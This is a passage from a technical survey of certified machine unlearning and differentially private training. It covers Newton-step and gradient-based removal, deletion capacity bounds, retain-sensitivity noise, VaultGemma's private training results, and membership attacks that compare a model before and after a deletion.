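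To mask the residual, they tilt the loss before training by adding a term bᵀθ, where b is a random vector. The gradient of the tilted loss on the retained records at θ⁻ is u. Moving u to the other side of the equation shows that θ⁻ exactly minimizes the same loss with the tilt b − u. An attacker who wants to tell unlearning from retraining therefore has to tell b − u from b, and this is the familiar problem of hiding a short shift under noise. If r bounds the length of u, normal noise with standard deviation

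$$\sigma = \frac{r\sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

in each entry of b is enough. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the example needs σ ≈ 0.98. The tilt moves the trained weights by roughly H⁻¹b, which has a standard deviation of at most 0.002 in any direction, a tenth of the noise that the bolt-on method needs for full differential privacy. The shift is largest where the loss is flattest, so the noise falls mostly where it does the least harm.

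The engineer chooses σ before training, which limits the total residual that removals can leave. After one removal, the current weights exactly minimize the loss for a slightly different tilt, so the same argument applies to the next removal. The residuals add up, and once their total bound exceeds σε/√(2 ln(1.5/δ)), the engineer has to retrain with a fresh b. Removing m records in one step adds more to the bound than removing them one by one, because the bound grows with m² when the engineer computes the Hessian only once.

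The worst-case bound would exhaust most budgets quickly, so Guo and colleagues use a bound calculated from the actual step and data. In a test on distinguishing handwritten 3s from 8s, this bound was several orders of magnitude lower than the worst case, though still far above the true residual. Removing oddly shaped digits required the largest steps and removing typical ones the smallest, which is consistent with the finding that models memorize unusual records most.

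They also tested linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks. On a million photographs of scenes, with features from a network pretrained on public images, accuracy fell from 88.6% for an ordinary classifier to 83.3% for one that supported over 10,000 removals at ε = 1. A removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. On film reviews, with features from a pretrained language model, a removal took 0.07 seconds and retraining took 61.5 seconds. The certificate covers only the data used to train the linear layer, not the pretraining data.

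When no public data are available, an engineer can train the features with DP-SGD and add their privacy guarantee to the linear layer's removal guarantee. On photographs of house numbers, Guo and colleagues compared this combination with a network trained entirely by DP-SGD, both set to support ten removals. At ε ≈ 0.1, the combination reached 71.2% accuracy and the fully private network reached 22.7%. The linear layer needs much less noise and can partly correct for the noise in the features.

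Sekhari and colleagues later studied deletion capacity, the number of records a model can forget while its error stays within a set limit. Their method takes a Newton step and then adds noise.

### Gradient steps after every request

A removal budget eventually runs out, which is a problem for a service that receives requests for years. Neel and colleagues call an unlearning algorithm "strong" if, as requests accumulate, its error does not grow and its computation per request grows at most logarithmically. Their method, Descent-to-Delete, meets this definition using ordinary gradient descent, whereas the Newton method does not because its residual accumulates.

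After each request, the engineer takes the current weights, runs K steps of gradient descent on all the remaining data, and publishes the result with Gaussian noise. With a step size of 2/(β + μ), each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most

$$a = \frac{\beta - \mu}{\beta + \mu}.$$

A request also moves the minimum itself, by at most 4G/(μn) as long as at least half of the original number of records remains. If the weights were within e_{i−1} of the old minimum before request i, then afterwards

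$$e_i \le a^K\Big(e_{i-1} + \frac{4G}{\mu n}\Big).$$

Contraction keeps this from building up. Suppose e_{i−1} is at most

$$E = \frac{4G}{\mu n}\cdot\frac{a^K}{1 - a^K}.$$

Substituting E on the right gives E again, so the error stays below E however many requests arrive. The K steps shrink old and new errors by the same factor and remove as much error as each request adds. The retrained model is also within E of the minimum, so noise scaled to a sensitivity of 2E hides the difference between the two models.

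With β = 1, the running example has a ≈ 0.98. After K = 300 steps the sensitivity is 0.00004, a hundredth of the 0.004 for bolt-on noise, and every 35 further steps halve it. Each step is a pass over all the data, so a deletion takes 300 passes. Retraining by the same method from a random start in a ball of radius 1 takes 611, so a deletion takes about half the computation of retraining. The saving is larger when the minimum moves less, and smaller when the engineer demands very little noise. Later work replaced the full gradients with stochastic ones.

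The method stores weights between requests, and its protection against intruders depends on which weights it stores. In the version that needs less computation, the engineer publishes noisy weights but continues from the noiseless ones, which must stay secret. The noiseless weights may still contain traces of every deleted record, and the guarantee does not protect against an intruder who copies them. In what Neel and colleagues call "perfect" unlearning, the engineer keeps only the published weights, so the public model's guarantee also covers anything an intruder could find.

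The perfect version starts each request from noisy weights and needs extra steps to recover from the noise. With 50 weights, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the theorem requires about 567 passes at the first request and 585 at the thousandth. Retraining to the same precision would take 737 passes, so most of the saving disappears. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, Neel and colleagues add a penalty on large weights to create the necessary curvature. They found no perfect method with useful parameters for that case.

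Fresh noise at each publication also protects against someone who sees the model both before and after a deletion, because the two outputs together are still differentially private, with parameters 2ε and 2δ. The Newton method lacks this protection because it draws its noise once, at training, and then updates the weights deterministically. Attacks on series of published models exploit this weakness.

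### Keeping the old run when chance allows

In *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability*, Ullah, Mai and colleagues (2021) aimed for forgetting with ε = δ = 0. They started from the idea that retraining produces a random model, so the existing model may already be a valid draw from the distribution of retrained models.

The relevant measure is the total variation distance between two distributions P and Q, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event:

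$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_S |P(S) - Q(S)|.$$

An algorithm is ρ-TV-stable if this distance is at most ρ for any two datasets that differ in one record. Suppose training on D yields model 1 or model 2 with probability 0.5 each, and training without one record yields them with probabilities 0.45 and 0.55. The distance is then 0.05. When the record's owner asks for deletion, the engineer keeps the current model if it is model 2. If it is model 1, the engineer keeps it with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches to model 2. The probability of ending with model 1 is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, the same as after retraining without the record, and the model changes with probability only 0.05.

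This couples the old run with a hypothetical new one. The best possible coupling, called a maximal coupling, makes the two results equal with probability 1 − TV(P, Q). The stability constant therefore determines how often the engineer has to recompute, while the forgetting is exact for any ρ. Keeping the old model every time would be a poor substitute, because it would give only ε = 0 with δ = 0.05, far above 1/n.

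Ullah and colleagues built two training algorithms with this property. The first is ordinary SGD with batches that contain only about ρn records in total. For ρ = 0.05 and n = 50,000, that is 2,500 draws, so the run uses any particular record with a probability of about 5%. To forget a record, the engineer looks it up in the saved list of batches. If it is not there, the run is already a valid run on the remaining data; otherwise, training resumes from the first batch that contained it. Their general bound on the chance of recomputing is 2ρ per request.

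Removing data from such a model is easy because it was trained on so little. Its loss exceeds the minimum by an amount of order GR/√(ρn), where R is the diameter of the region that contains the weights. With R = 2, this is 0.04, compared with 0.009 for ρ = 1.

The second algorithm can use more of the data because it adds Gaussian noise at each step, much like DP-SGD. Let ξ be a saved noisy gradient, drawn from a normal distribution centered at the batch gradient g. To forget a record, the engineer goes through the batches that contain it and replaces it with a random other record, which changes g to g′. With φ for the corresponding normal densities, the engineer keeps ξ with probability

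$$\min\Big(1, \frac{\varphi_{g'}(\xi)}{\varphi_g(\xi)}\Big).$$

If g and g′ are a tenth of the noise's standard deviation apart, ξ passes the test 96% of the time. The first time ξ fails, the engineer replaces it with its mirror image, g + g′ − ξ, and retrains from that step on. The result has the correct distribution because the accepted values cover the region where the two bell curves overlap, and the mirror images of the rejected values fill in the rest of the new curve. Checking takes little computation, because only the batches with the deleted record need it and each check requires only two new gradients.

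Testing step by step is not a maximal coupling, however. For one request the chance of recomputing can be as high as ρ√T/4, which for ρ = 0.05 and 100 steps is 12.5% instead of 5%. To bring it back to about one deletion in twenty, Ullah and colleagues lower the stability constant by a factor of √T, which means more noise, and use an accelerated form of SGD that needs fewer steps. The excess loss is then of order

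$$\Big(\frac{\beta^{1/4} G R^{3/2}\sqrt{d}}{\rho n}\Big)^{4/5}.$$

In the example, this is about 0.02 for 50 weights, half the first algorithm's value. For a million weights it rises to about 1.1, while the first algorithm's value is still 0.04.

Neither proof of exactness uses convexity. The coupling works for any loss that is a sum over records, including a deep network's, and clipping the gradients keeps the recomputations rare. But the noise has to be heavy. Ullah and colleagues calculate that a noisy run with stability ρ is also differentially private with ε = ρ√(ln(1/δ)), so ρ = 0.05 and δ = 0.00001 give ε = 0.17. Even at ε = 2, where Abadi and colleagues' private image classifier had already lost much of its accuracy, ρ would be about 0.6. Over thousands of steps, the bound would then allow recomputation at every request.

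### As many weights as records

The examples so far have far fewer weights than records. In *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) studied the Newton step when d grows in proportion to n. In that setting, the total penalty on large weights typically stays fixed as records are added, so the penalty per record, μ, shrinks like 1/n. The residual in the bound of Guo and colleagues, 4τG²/(μ²(n − 1)), therefore grows with n instead of shrinking.

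Zou and colleagues replaced this worst case with a bound that holds for most datasets drawn from a normal distribution. Ignoring logarithmic factors, one Newton step leaves a distance of about m^{3/2}/√n to the retrained weights, and two steps leave about m³/n. They then add Laplace noise, the kind that achieves δ = 0, whose length is about d times the distance divided by ε. A new record points in an essentially random direction, so noise of a given length changes its score by about that length divided by √d. For a single forgotten record and d = n, the change after one step is

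$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\cdot\frac{d}{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon},$$

which does not shrink however large the dataset. After two steps it is 1/(ε√n). They concluded that one step is not enough even for one record, while two suffice for any fixed number.

*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, traced the problem to the noise. It used Gaussian noise, whose length grows with √d instead of d. The change in score after one step then falls to 1/(ε√n), so the second step is unnecessary. The paper's theorem allows the forget set to grow almost as fast as n^{1/4}.

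Pandey and colleagues simulated logistic regression with d = n between 500 and 5,000 and measured how far the loss on new data differed between the unlearned and the retrained model. After one step, the difference stayed flat as d grew with Laplace noise, but fell roughly as 1/√d with normal noise. Both methods had ε = 0.75, but they define ε differently. For the method with normal noise, it is the distance between two normal distributions in standard deviations, and 0.75 corresponds to an ordinary ε of about 3.1 at δ = 0.00001. Part of that method's advantage at any given size therefore comes from a weaker guarantee, though this cannot explain why the difference shrinks with d only under normal noise.

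Unlike the earlier certificates, both theorems require a typical dataset with few extreme values. For such a dataset, they cover every possible forget set of the permitted size. They may not apply to real data with heavy outliers.

### Repeated Newton steps

A single Newton step works only if the retrained model is close to the current one, which is not the case when a company has to forget a large share of its data. Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, proved that repeated steps reach the retrained model from any distance. Their proof covers linear models with a loss whose third derivative is at most a constant M times its second, with M = 1 for logistic regression. Each step adds a term to the Hessian proportional to the size of the current gradient. This shortens the early steps, when the quadratic approximation is least reliable.

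They also replace the worst-case gradient G with π, the length of the forget set's average gradient, including the penalty, at the weights in question. The distance between the original and retrained models is at most mπ/(nμ), with π measured at the retrained model. If that model predicts the forgotten records well, as it would an ordinary picture of a cat, there is little to undo. For a quadratic penalty, their proof bounds the number of steps by

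$$K \le \frac{2Mm\pi}{(n-m)\mu} + 2\ln\frac{g_0}{g_K},$$

where π now refers to the original model and g₀ and g_K are the lengths of the gradient at the start and the end. (The theorem as printed has the square root of mπ/(nμ) in the first term, which the proof does not support when that ratio is above 1.) Reducing the gradient a thousandfold adds at most 14 steps to the bound. Gradient descent in the running example needs about 345 passes for the same gain in precision.

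The noise follows the shape of the data, with more in directions where the retained records vary little, so the final weights can satisfy the certificate with less damage to predictions. Doikov and Koloskova note that their step count, unlike that of gradient descent, does not depend on the overall size of the data. This requires a penalty that measures the weights in the same data-dependent way. With an ordinary penalty on the length of the weight vector, the step count depends on the size of the data again, through a smaller μ.

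### Assumptions, storage and cost

| Method | Assumptions | Guarantee | Kept between requests | Work per deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, one Newton step | Linear model, convex loss with penalty, trained to the exact minimum | (ε, δ), until the budget runs out | Weights, Hessian, retained data | Inverting a d × d matrix |
| Neel and colleagues, secret state | Strongly convex, smooth, bounded gradients | (ε, δ) for the published model | Noiseless weights, retained data | K passes |
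| Neel and colleagues, "perfect" | Same | (ε, δ) for the stored state too | Published weights, retained data | More passes, growing very slowly |
| Ullah and colleagues, coupling | Convex for accuracy, bounded gradients for speed, neither for exactness | Exact, including the stored state | Record of every training step, retained data | A quick check, and retraining for about a fraction ρ of requests |
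| Pandey and colleagues, one Newton step | Penalized linear model, typical data without extreme values | Gaussian version of (ε, δ), for most datasets | Weights, gradient or Hessian information | Inverting a d × d matrix |
| Doikov and Koloskova, repeated Newton steps | Linear model, logistic or similar loss with penalty, exact minimum | (ε, δ) | Weights, retained data | A few passes, each with a d × d system to solve |

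For a model with 50 weights, inverting the Hessian takes a fraction of a second, so the Newton methods are the obvious choice. With a million weights, the Hessian has a trillion entries and takes up about four terabytes, so only gradient methods remain practical. The coupling method avoids the Hessian but stores four vectors at every noisy step, each with one number per weight. A run of 10,000 steps with a million weights therefore needs 160 gigabytes of storage.

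## Since 2021: whether private training makes deletion unnecessary

The methods for convex models do some work at every deletion, such as a Newton step or a few hundred passes of gradient descent. A model trained with differential privacy is already close to one that never saw the record, so the company can delete the record and leave the model alone. It doesn't have to keep the training data, which an intruder might steal, for later retraining. It also never publishes a second model that someone could compare with the first to work out what was deleted. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, call this an "unlearning bonus", meaning that a company that has accepted lower accuracy in exchange for privacy also gets some forgetting without doing anything more.

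### Group privacy

The bonus shrinks when the forget set F holds more than one record. Suppose A is (ε, δ)-differentially private, and remove the m records one at a time. Each removal costs a factor e^ε and an additional δ, and later factors multiply the earlier δ's. After m removals,

$$P[A(D) \in S] \le e^{m\varepsilon}\,P[A(D \setminus F) \in S] + \delta\,\big(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(m-1)\varepsilon}\big).$$

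This rule is called group privacy. Textbooks often replace the sum with the simpler upper bound m·e^((m−1)ε). For ten records at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the total ε is 10, and the total δ is 0.13 using the sum or 0.81 using the simpler bound. Little protection remains either way. Even with the smaller δ, a test with a false-positive rate of 1% could detect 99.996% of the models that had trained on the ten records.

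The group privacy bound holds for every private algorithm, so it overstates the privacy loss of particular ones. If the privacy comes from Gaussian noise added to the finished weights, deleting ten records shifts the weights at most ten times as far as deleting one can. The exact relation between ε and δ for Gaussian noise gives δ = 0.004 at ε = 10. Keeping δ at 0.00001 requires ε ≈ 14.4, which is still a very weak guarantee.

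If ten unrelated people each ask for deletion, their requests do not weaken one another's protection. For each person, the model remains (1, 0.00001)-indistinguishable from one trained on everyone else's data. Certified unlearning, however, requires a comparison with a model trained without all ten, and the larger ε applies to that comparison. The larger ε matters in practice when the records are related, for instance because they come from one person or one family.

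An engineer who wants a fixed guarantee for m records has to plan for them before training and add about m times as much noise, which reduces accuracy correspondingly.

### Deletion capacity

Sekhari and colleagues measure this trade-off by the *deletion capacity*, the largest number of records m that can be deleted while the expected loss on new data stays within 0.01 of the best achievable, even if an adversary chooses the records.

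Perfect unlearning has a limited capacity too. Suppose the 50,000 records are coin flips, half 0 and half 1, and the loss is (θ − z)², so the best weight is 0.5. If 8,333 people whose record is a 1 ask for deletion, the average of the remaining records is 0.4, and the loss on new flips is 0.01 above the minimum. The capacity is therefore about a sixth of n, even though subtracting the deleted records from the average removes them exactly. Sekhari and colleagues proved that for some losses no method has a capacity above a fixed fraction of n, even if it can use all the retained data.

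Private training alone does much worse as the number of weights d grows. Leaving out logarithms and constants, Sekhari and colleagues found the capacities

$$m \approx \frac{n\varepsilon}{\sqrt d} \ \text{ for private training alone,} \qquad m \approx \frac{n\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{d^{1/4}} \ \text{ for an unlearner that sees } F.$$

With n = 50,000, d = 10,000 and ε = 1, these formulas give 500 and 5,000 records.

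The difference comes from how far apart the two models are when noise is added. For a strongly convex loss, removing m records moves the minimum by a distance of order m/n. Private training has to hide that whole distance because it adds noise before anyone knows which records will be deleted. The noise therefore has a standard deviation of order m/(nε) per weight and a total length of order √d·m/(nε). Since the loss rises by at most G per unit of distance, keeping the rise below a constant limits m to about nε/√d.

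An unlearner that sees F can first close most of the gap with a Newton step, much like that of Guo and colleagues. Sekhari and colleagues compute the step without the retained data, by storing the Hessian of the loss and subtracting the forget set's share when a request arrives. If the Hessian of the loss changes by at most τ per unit of distance, the remaining gap to the retrained model is at most

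$$\frac{2\tau G^2 m^2}{\mu^3 n^2}.$$

The noise only has to hide this gap, which is of order m²/n². The length of the noise vector is of order √d·m²/(n²ε), and setting that equal to a constant gives m ≈ n√ε/d^{1/4}.

The formulas describe growth rates, and the constants can cancel the advantage. The proof starts from a distance of 2mG/(μn), so the Newton step improves the bound by a factor of μ²n/(τGm). In the running example, with G = 1, μ = 0.01 and the value τ = 1/4 used earlier for logistic regression, that factor is 20 for one record and 1 for 20 records. Beyond 20 records, the step makes the bound worse. With μ = 0.1, that threshold would be 2,000 records.

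Handling many separate requests this way is slow because each one requires inverting a new d × d matrix. Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022), in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*, reuse the inverse of the original Hessian and reach the same capacity with about d² operations per request instead of d³. The theorems take the penalty on large weights as given, but engineers often choose it by cross-validation, which compares several penalties on held-out parts of the data. The forgotten records may have influenced that choice. Suriyakumar and Wilson proved that all the approximate methods introduced up to then fail to unlearn when the penalty is chosen this way. Private training has the same problem unless the tuning is private too.

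### The exact limit for private training

Sekhari and colleagues left open how far private training could be improved. Their impossibility result covered only the extreme case: when n is below about √d/ε, it cannot forget even one record. Huang and Canonne settled the question for convex losses. If γ is the allowed rise in loss, the capacity is

$$m = \Theta\!\left(\frac{n\varepsilon\gamma}{\sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)}}\right),$$

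where Θ means that the formula is right up to a constant factor. For strongly convex losses √γ replaces γ. Setting the constant to 1, with n = 50,000, ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and γ = 0.01, the convex formula gives about 21 records for a model with 50 weights. For a million weights it gives 0.15, which is less than one record.

Huang and Canonne show that this capacity is achievable by taking a noisy form of SGD with known accuracy and increasing its noise in proportion to m. They avoid the excessive growth of δ under the general group rule by tracking the privacy loss in a form suited to Gaussian noise, where going from one record to m multiplies the relevant parameter by m².

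The proof of the opposite direction uses the problem of privately publishing the average of n vectors, for which other researchers had already proved a minimum error. The limit on m follows from a copying argument. If each of n/m records is copied m times, the average stays the same, but replacing one original record now replaces m records in the larger dataset. An algorithm that hides groups of m among n records would therefore also hide single records among n/m, so its error must be at least the known minimum for n/m records.

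Huang and Canonne's limit holds for methods that ignore the forget set, as private training alone does. They state it for any method that stores nothing besides the model, which is too broad. The loss in their proof depends only on the average of the records, so a company could store the exact average as its model. When asked to delete records, it could subtract the forget set and rescale the result to get the best weights. This forgets perfectly with no other stored information, and d does not limit the capacity.

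### What any method must lose

*Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (Regehr, Kamath and Lowy, 2026) studies how accurate an unlearned model can be when computation and storage are unlimited. The table gives the excess loss on new data for several methods, omitting constants and logarithms. The last column evaluates each formula for n = 50,000, d = 50, ε = 1 and 500 deleted records.

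| Method | Excess loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Private training with δ = 0 | 1/n + d²m²/(ε²n²) | 0.25 |
| Newton step with noise, δ = 0 | 1/n + (m/n)² + d²m⁴/(ε²n⁴) | 0.000145 |
| Retraining | 1/n + (m/n)² | 0.000120 |
| Best possible | 1/n + (m/n)²·e^(−2ε/(d+2)) | 0.000116 |

The term 1/n is the ordinary error from learning on a finite sample. The term (m/n)² comes from the adversary's choice of records, as in the coin example. Private training is about 2,000 times worse than retraining here. Allowing δ = 0.00001 lowers its value to about 0.06 by Huang and Canonne's formula for strongly convex losses, which is still hundreds of times worse than retraining.

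The error bound for retraining has no term that grows with d, the number of weights, so retraining can forget a constant fraction of the data however large the model is. The factor d^{1/4} in the capacity of Sekhari and colleagues therefore comes from avoiding retraining, not from a basic limit on forgetting.

Regehr and colleagues proved that no method can beat the last row by more than a factor that depends on β/μ. Their proof uses datasets in which most records are zero and a small fraction equal some vector v. An adversary can delete every copy of v, leaving only zeros. Whatever v was, the unlearned model must then be indistinguishable from a model retrained on zeros. But to predict new data well, the unlearned model must lie near a different point for each v. The retrained model must therefore land near each of these points with probability of roughly e^(−ε) or more, so there can be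 only about e^ε of them. The number of well-separated points in d dimensions grows exponentially in d, so an unlearned model can retain useful information about v only if ε is comparable to d.

At larger ε, the optimal algorithm usually returns a point close to the solution on the full data, including the deleted records. To satisfy the certificate, a run with an empty request must also return, with a small probability, points from a wide region around its own solution. The gain in accuracy thus comes from keeping the influence that the request was meant to remove. With 50 weights, reducing the (m/n)² term tenfold requires ε ≈ 60, which is too large for the certificate to limit an attacker in practice. For any ε that offers real protection, retraining is essentially the most accurate method, though other methods can still save computation.

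Regehr and colleagues also found that allowing δ > 0 hardly helps unlearning, while in differential privacy it often improves accuracy considerably.

### Noise fitted to the retained data

Differential privacy must hide any record in any dataset, so its noise has to cover the worst case over all datasets. Unlearning compares two models that share the same retained data, and only the forgotten records need hiding. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, use this to reduce the noise. Let R be the retain set and f the weights that a method produces before it adds noise. When the method leaves the model unchanged, the *retain sensitivity* is

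$$\Delta(R) = \max_{|Z| \le m}\,\|f(R \cup Z) - f(R)\|,$$

the farthest that any m additional records could have moved this particular model. For a method that first updates the weights, the same definition applies to the updated weights.

The median shows how large the reduction can be. If all values lie between 0 and 1, one record can move the median by as much as 0.5, which can happen when about half the values are 0 and the rest are 1. If the retained data are 50,001 evenly spaced values, adding one record moves the median by at most 0.00001, so one fifty-thousandth of the noise is enough.

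For models trained by minimizing a loss, the gain comes from curvature. The worst-case bound on the distance is mG/(μn), where μ is often just the strength of the penalty on large weights, but the retained records usually add curvature too. If the average loss on R has strong convexity μ_R, the bound shrinks by a factor of μ_R/μ, and the bound after a Newton step shrinks by the cube of that factor. For example, if μ = 0.0001 and the retained data add a curvature of at least 0.01 in every direction, the noise falls by a factor of about 100, or about a million after a Newton step.

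The same calculation improves the guarantee of some models that are already private. If a company added Gaussian noise for the worst case, but the retained data allow only a fraction C of the worst-case shift, then the guarantee for forgetting m records is mCε instead of mε. With C = 0.01 and ε = 1, the guarantee for forgetting ten records is 0.1, and the company still doesn't have to change the model.

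### Whether the noise level leaks

Differential privacy does not allow an engineer to set the noise according to the actual dataset's sensitivity, because the amount of noise can reveal a record. For example, a dataset of 25,001 zeros and 24,999 ones has a median of 0, and adding any one record leaves it at 0, so a rule based on retain sensitivity adds no noise and publishes exactly 0. If one of the zeros is removed, a single additional record could move the median to 0.5, so the rule adds noise with a standard deviation of about 2.4 at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Anyone who sees a published value other than 0 then knows that the record is missing.

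This leak concerns the retained records, not the forgotten ones. The unlearned model and its retrained reference are both based on the same R, so they get the same amount of noise, and that amount contains no information about F. In the example, the exposed record is one that might still be in the retained data. Heinzler and colleagues acknowledge that certified unlearning need not protect the people whose records stay. A company that fits its noise to R may therefore reveal something about one person when it honours another's request. The private model in the previous example avoids this because its noise is fixed in advance for the worst case.

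Fitting the noise to the forgotten record's own influence has two problems, although it seems to require even less noise because most records barely move a model. First, a retrained model has never seen the record, so it can't be used to determine how much noise to add on its side of the comparison. Second, an attacker who knows the retained data can compute the noiseless retrained weights and subtract them from the released weights. With a million weights, the spread of the differences gives the noise level to within about 0.07%, provided any remaining shift is small compared with the noise. The attacker can then infer from the noise level how influential the deleted record was.

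Heinzler and colleagues describe a method by Benarroch, Atif and Cappé that allows this dependence. Its retrained reference and the parameters of its certificate can both vary with the forget set. Such a certificate can hide the direction in which a record moved the weights, but it doesn't limit what can be learned about the record from the noise level.

### Tests of the smaller noise

Heinzler and colleagues tested the idea with logistic regression on the MNIST digits, after using a random projection to compress each image to between 15 and 50 numbers. They held ε and δ fixed, forgot one record, and compared noise based on retain sensitivity with noise based on the worst case. With weak penalties, worst-case noise left both Descent-to-Delete and the Newton method close to random guessing, while noise based on retain sensitivity brought them close to the accuracy of retraining. This improvement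 is useful because tuning for accuracy often selects a weak penalty.

The success was partly due to compression. With fewer dimensions, the retained images are more likely to vary in every direction, and that variation provides the additional curvature. In a linear model with more weights than records, some directions have no variation, so μ_R equals μ and this bound gives no improvement.

The gain also depends on the dataset. In another test, Heinzler and colleagues looked at the total weight of the lowest-weight set of links that connects a whole network. On a network of migration flows, the retain sensitivity was orders of magnitude below the worst case, which a few very large values had inflated, but on a network of Bitcoin users the two were almost equal. Calculating the retain sensitivity requires information about all the retained data. Heinzler and colleagues leave open how to do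 this efficiently, and if it takes as long as retraining, a company could retrain instead.

### Language models trained with differential privacy

None of these capacity results applies to deep networks, because their loss is not convex. DP-SGD can be used on them, since its proof needs only clipped gradients and noise, but how much accuracy it loses must be measured by experiment. The largest test so far is VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights that Google released in 2025. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), describes it as the largest openly available language model trained with differential privacy from the start. No larger successor appears to be public. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, June 2026) still presented it as Google's proof that differential privacy works at production scale.

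VaultGemma has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments). At ε = 2, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 1% can detect at most 7.4% of the models trained on a given record. If the sequences hold all 13 trillion tokens of the training data, the number of records, n, is about 12.7 billion, and δ is slightly larger than 1/n. The procedure used earlier to illustrate a large δ publishes whole records at random, but Gaussian noise does not fail in that way.

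A document, or one person's writing, can take up many sequences. The team cut long documents into pieces and packed short ones together. They also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy as a separate record. For a short document that appears in seven sequences, group privacy gives only ε = 14 and δ = 0.00002. For someone whose writing fills ten sequences, it gives ε = 20 and δ = 0.008. The true protection may be better than these general bounds, but the guarantee for one sequence is almost no help with a request to forget everything a person wrote.

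The price shows in standard tests, where the figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA, questions on social situations | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
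| TriviaQA, factual questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google trained Gemma 3 without differential privacy, and OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. The VaultGemma team judged their model comparable to models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap to Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses the design and training recipe of the older Gemma 2. The drop in performance is largest on factual questions, which fits how DP-SGD works, since it treats a fact that appears in only a few sequences much like a private detail.

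Private training also needs very large batches. VaultGemma used about 518,000 sequences per step for 100,000 steps, or about 53 trillion tokens in total. The model has a billion weights and was trained with a noise multiplier of 0.61, so at that batch size the length of the noise in each averaged gradient was about 4% of the maximum gradient length that clipping allows. With the same multiplier and a batch of 1,000, it would have been 19 times that maximum.

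In return, the model seems to store very little text word for word. The team gave it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorization, even when they counted continuations that differed from the original by up to 10%. All the earlier Gemma models had reproduced some passages. This test would miss subtler traces, such as those that membership inference attacks use, but the guarantee for single sequences limits those too.

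Many companies instead apply DP-SGD only when they fine-tune an existing model on their own data, as Sinha's talk recommends. They keep most of the original model's accuracy, and the guarantee covers the fine-tuning records but not the pretraining text. The VaultGemma team warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, because private fine-tuning does not erase what the model memorized earlier. Deleting a page from the pretraining data would still require retraining or an unlearning method that works on deep networks.

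## Since 2021: what the guarantee leaves unprotected

The certificates described so far compare one published model with one retrained model, for a forget set chosen without looking at the model. In practice, some observers will have saved the model from before the deletion, and some will ask for deletion because of what the model revealed. Observers also can't see how the company produced its new weights. Researchers have since worked out how much protection remains in these situations, and how much information an unlearning algorithm needs to match retraining at all.

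### Comparing the model before and after a deletion

Suppose a company publishes the average of ten numbers, 4.0, then deletes one number and publishes the new average, 3.5. Anyone who saved the first average can compute the deleted number as 10 × 4.0 − 9 × 3.5 = 8.5. The unlearning was perfect, with ε = δ = 0, because retraining also gives exactly 3.5. Yet the deletion exposed a number that no one could have computed from the first average alone.

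Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, turned this comparison into an attack on classifiers. The attacker queries both versions of the model with a record and passes the two sets of class probabilities to a second classifier, which guesses whether the company deleted that record. To train the second classifier, the attacker builds models on similar data and retrains them without certain records. The attacker then compares how the probabilities shift for those records and for records that were never in the training data.

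Against a decision tree that generalized well, an ordinary membership inference attack had an AUC close to 0.5, about as good as guessing. Comparing the two versions of the model raised the AUC to 0.89. The attack also worked when the company deleted several records at once, and even when the model output only its highest class probability. Differential privacy stopped the attack, and so did releasing only the predicted label.

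Noise in both releases limits any such attack, since two (ε, δ)-differentially private releases are together (2ε, 2δ)-differentially private. At ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the cap on the attacker's detection rate rises from 2.7% with one release to 7.4% with both.

Neel and colleagues state this limit for Descent-to-Delete, but the method's certificate does not guarantee it. The certificate only requires enough noise to mask the distance between the unlearned and the retrained model. In the running example, with 300 steps per deletion, that distance is at most 0.00004, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0002 per weight. Deleting a record can move the minimum by up to 0.002, or ten standard deviations of the noise. An attacker who knows the other records would easily notice such a shift. The limit of 2ε and 2δ therefore holds only if the noise masks the full influence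 of a record, which in this example requires about 50 times as much noise.

In *Forget Unlearning*, Chourasia and Shah (2022) leave before-and-after comparisons out of their analysis, arguing that the right to be forgotten does not cover information published before the request. This is hard to accept as a full answer because, in the example of the average, the first release revealed the number only once the second appeared.

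### Requests that depend on the model

People may ask for deletion because of something a model has revealed about them. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a company that collects requests, unlearns them together and publishes the final weights. The new model then reproduces the personal information of a man, Bob, who has no further chance to react. In a companion example, Alice can respond to the effects of other people's deletions. Many proofs assume that all requests are fixed in advance, but fixing them would leave people like Bob without a remedy.

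Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, showed how SISA can fail. SISA, a method by Bourtoule and colleagues that works with any kind of model, divides the training data at random into shards, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote. To forget a record, the engineer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. If the deletion requests do not depend on how the data was divided, the result has exactly the same distribution as full retraining.

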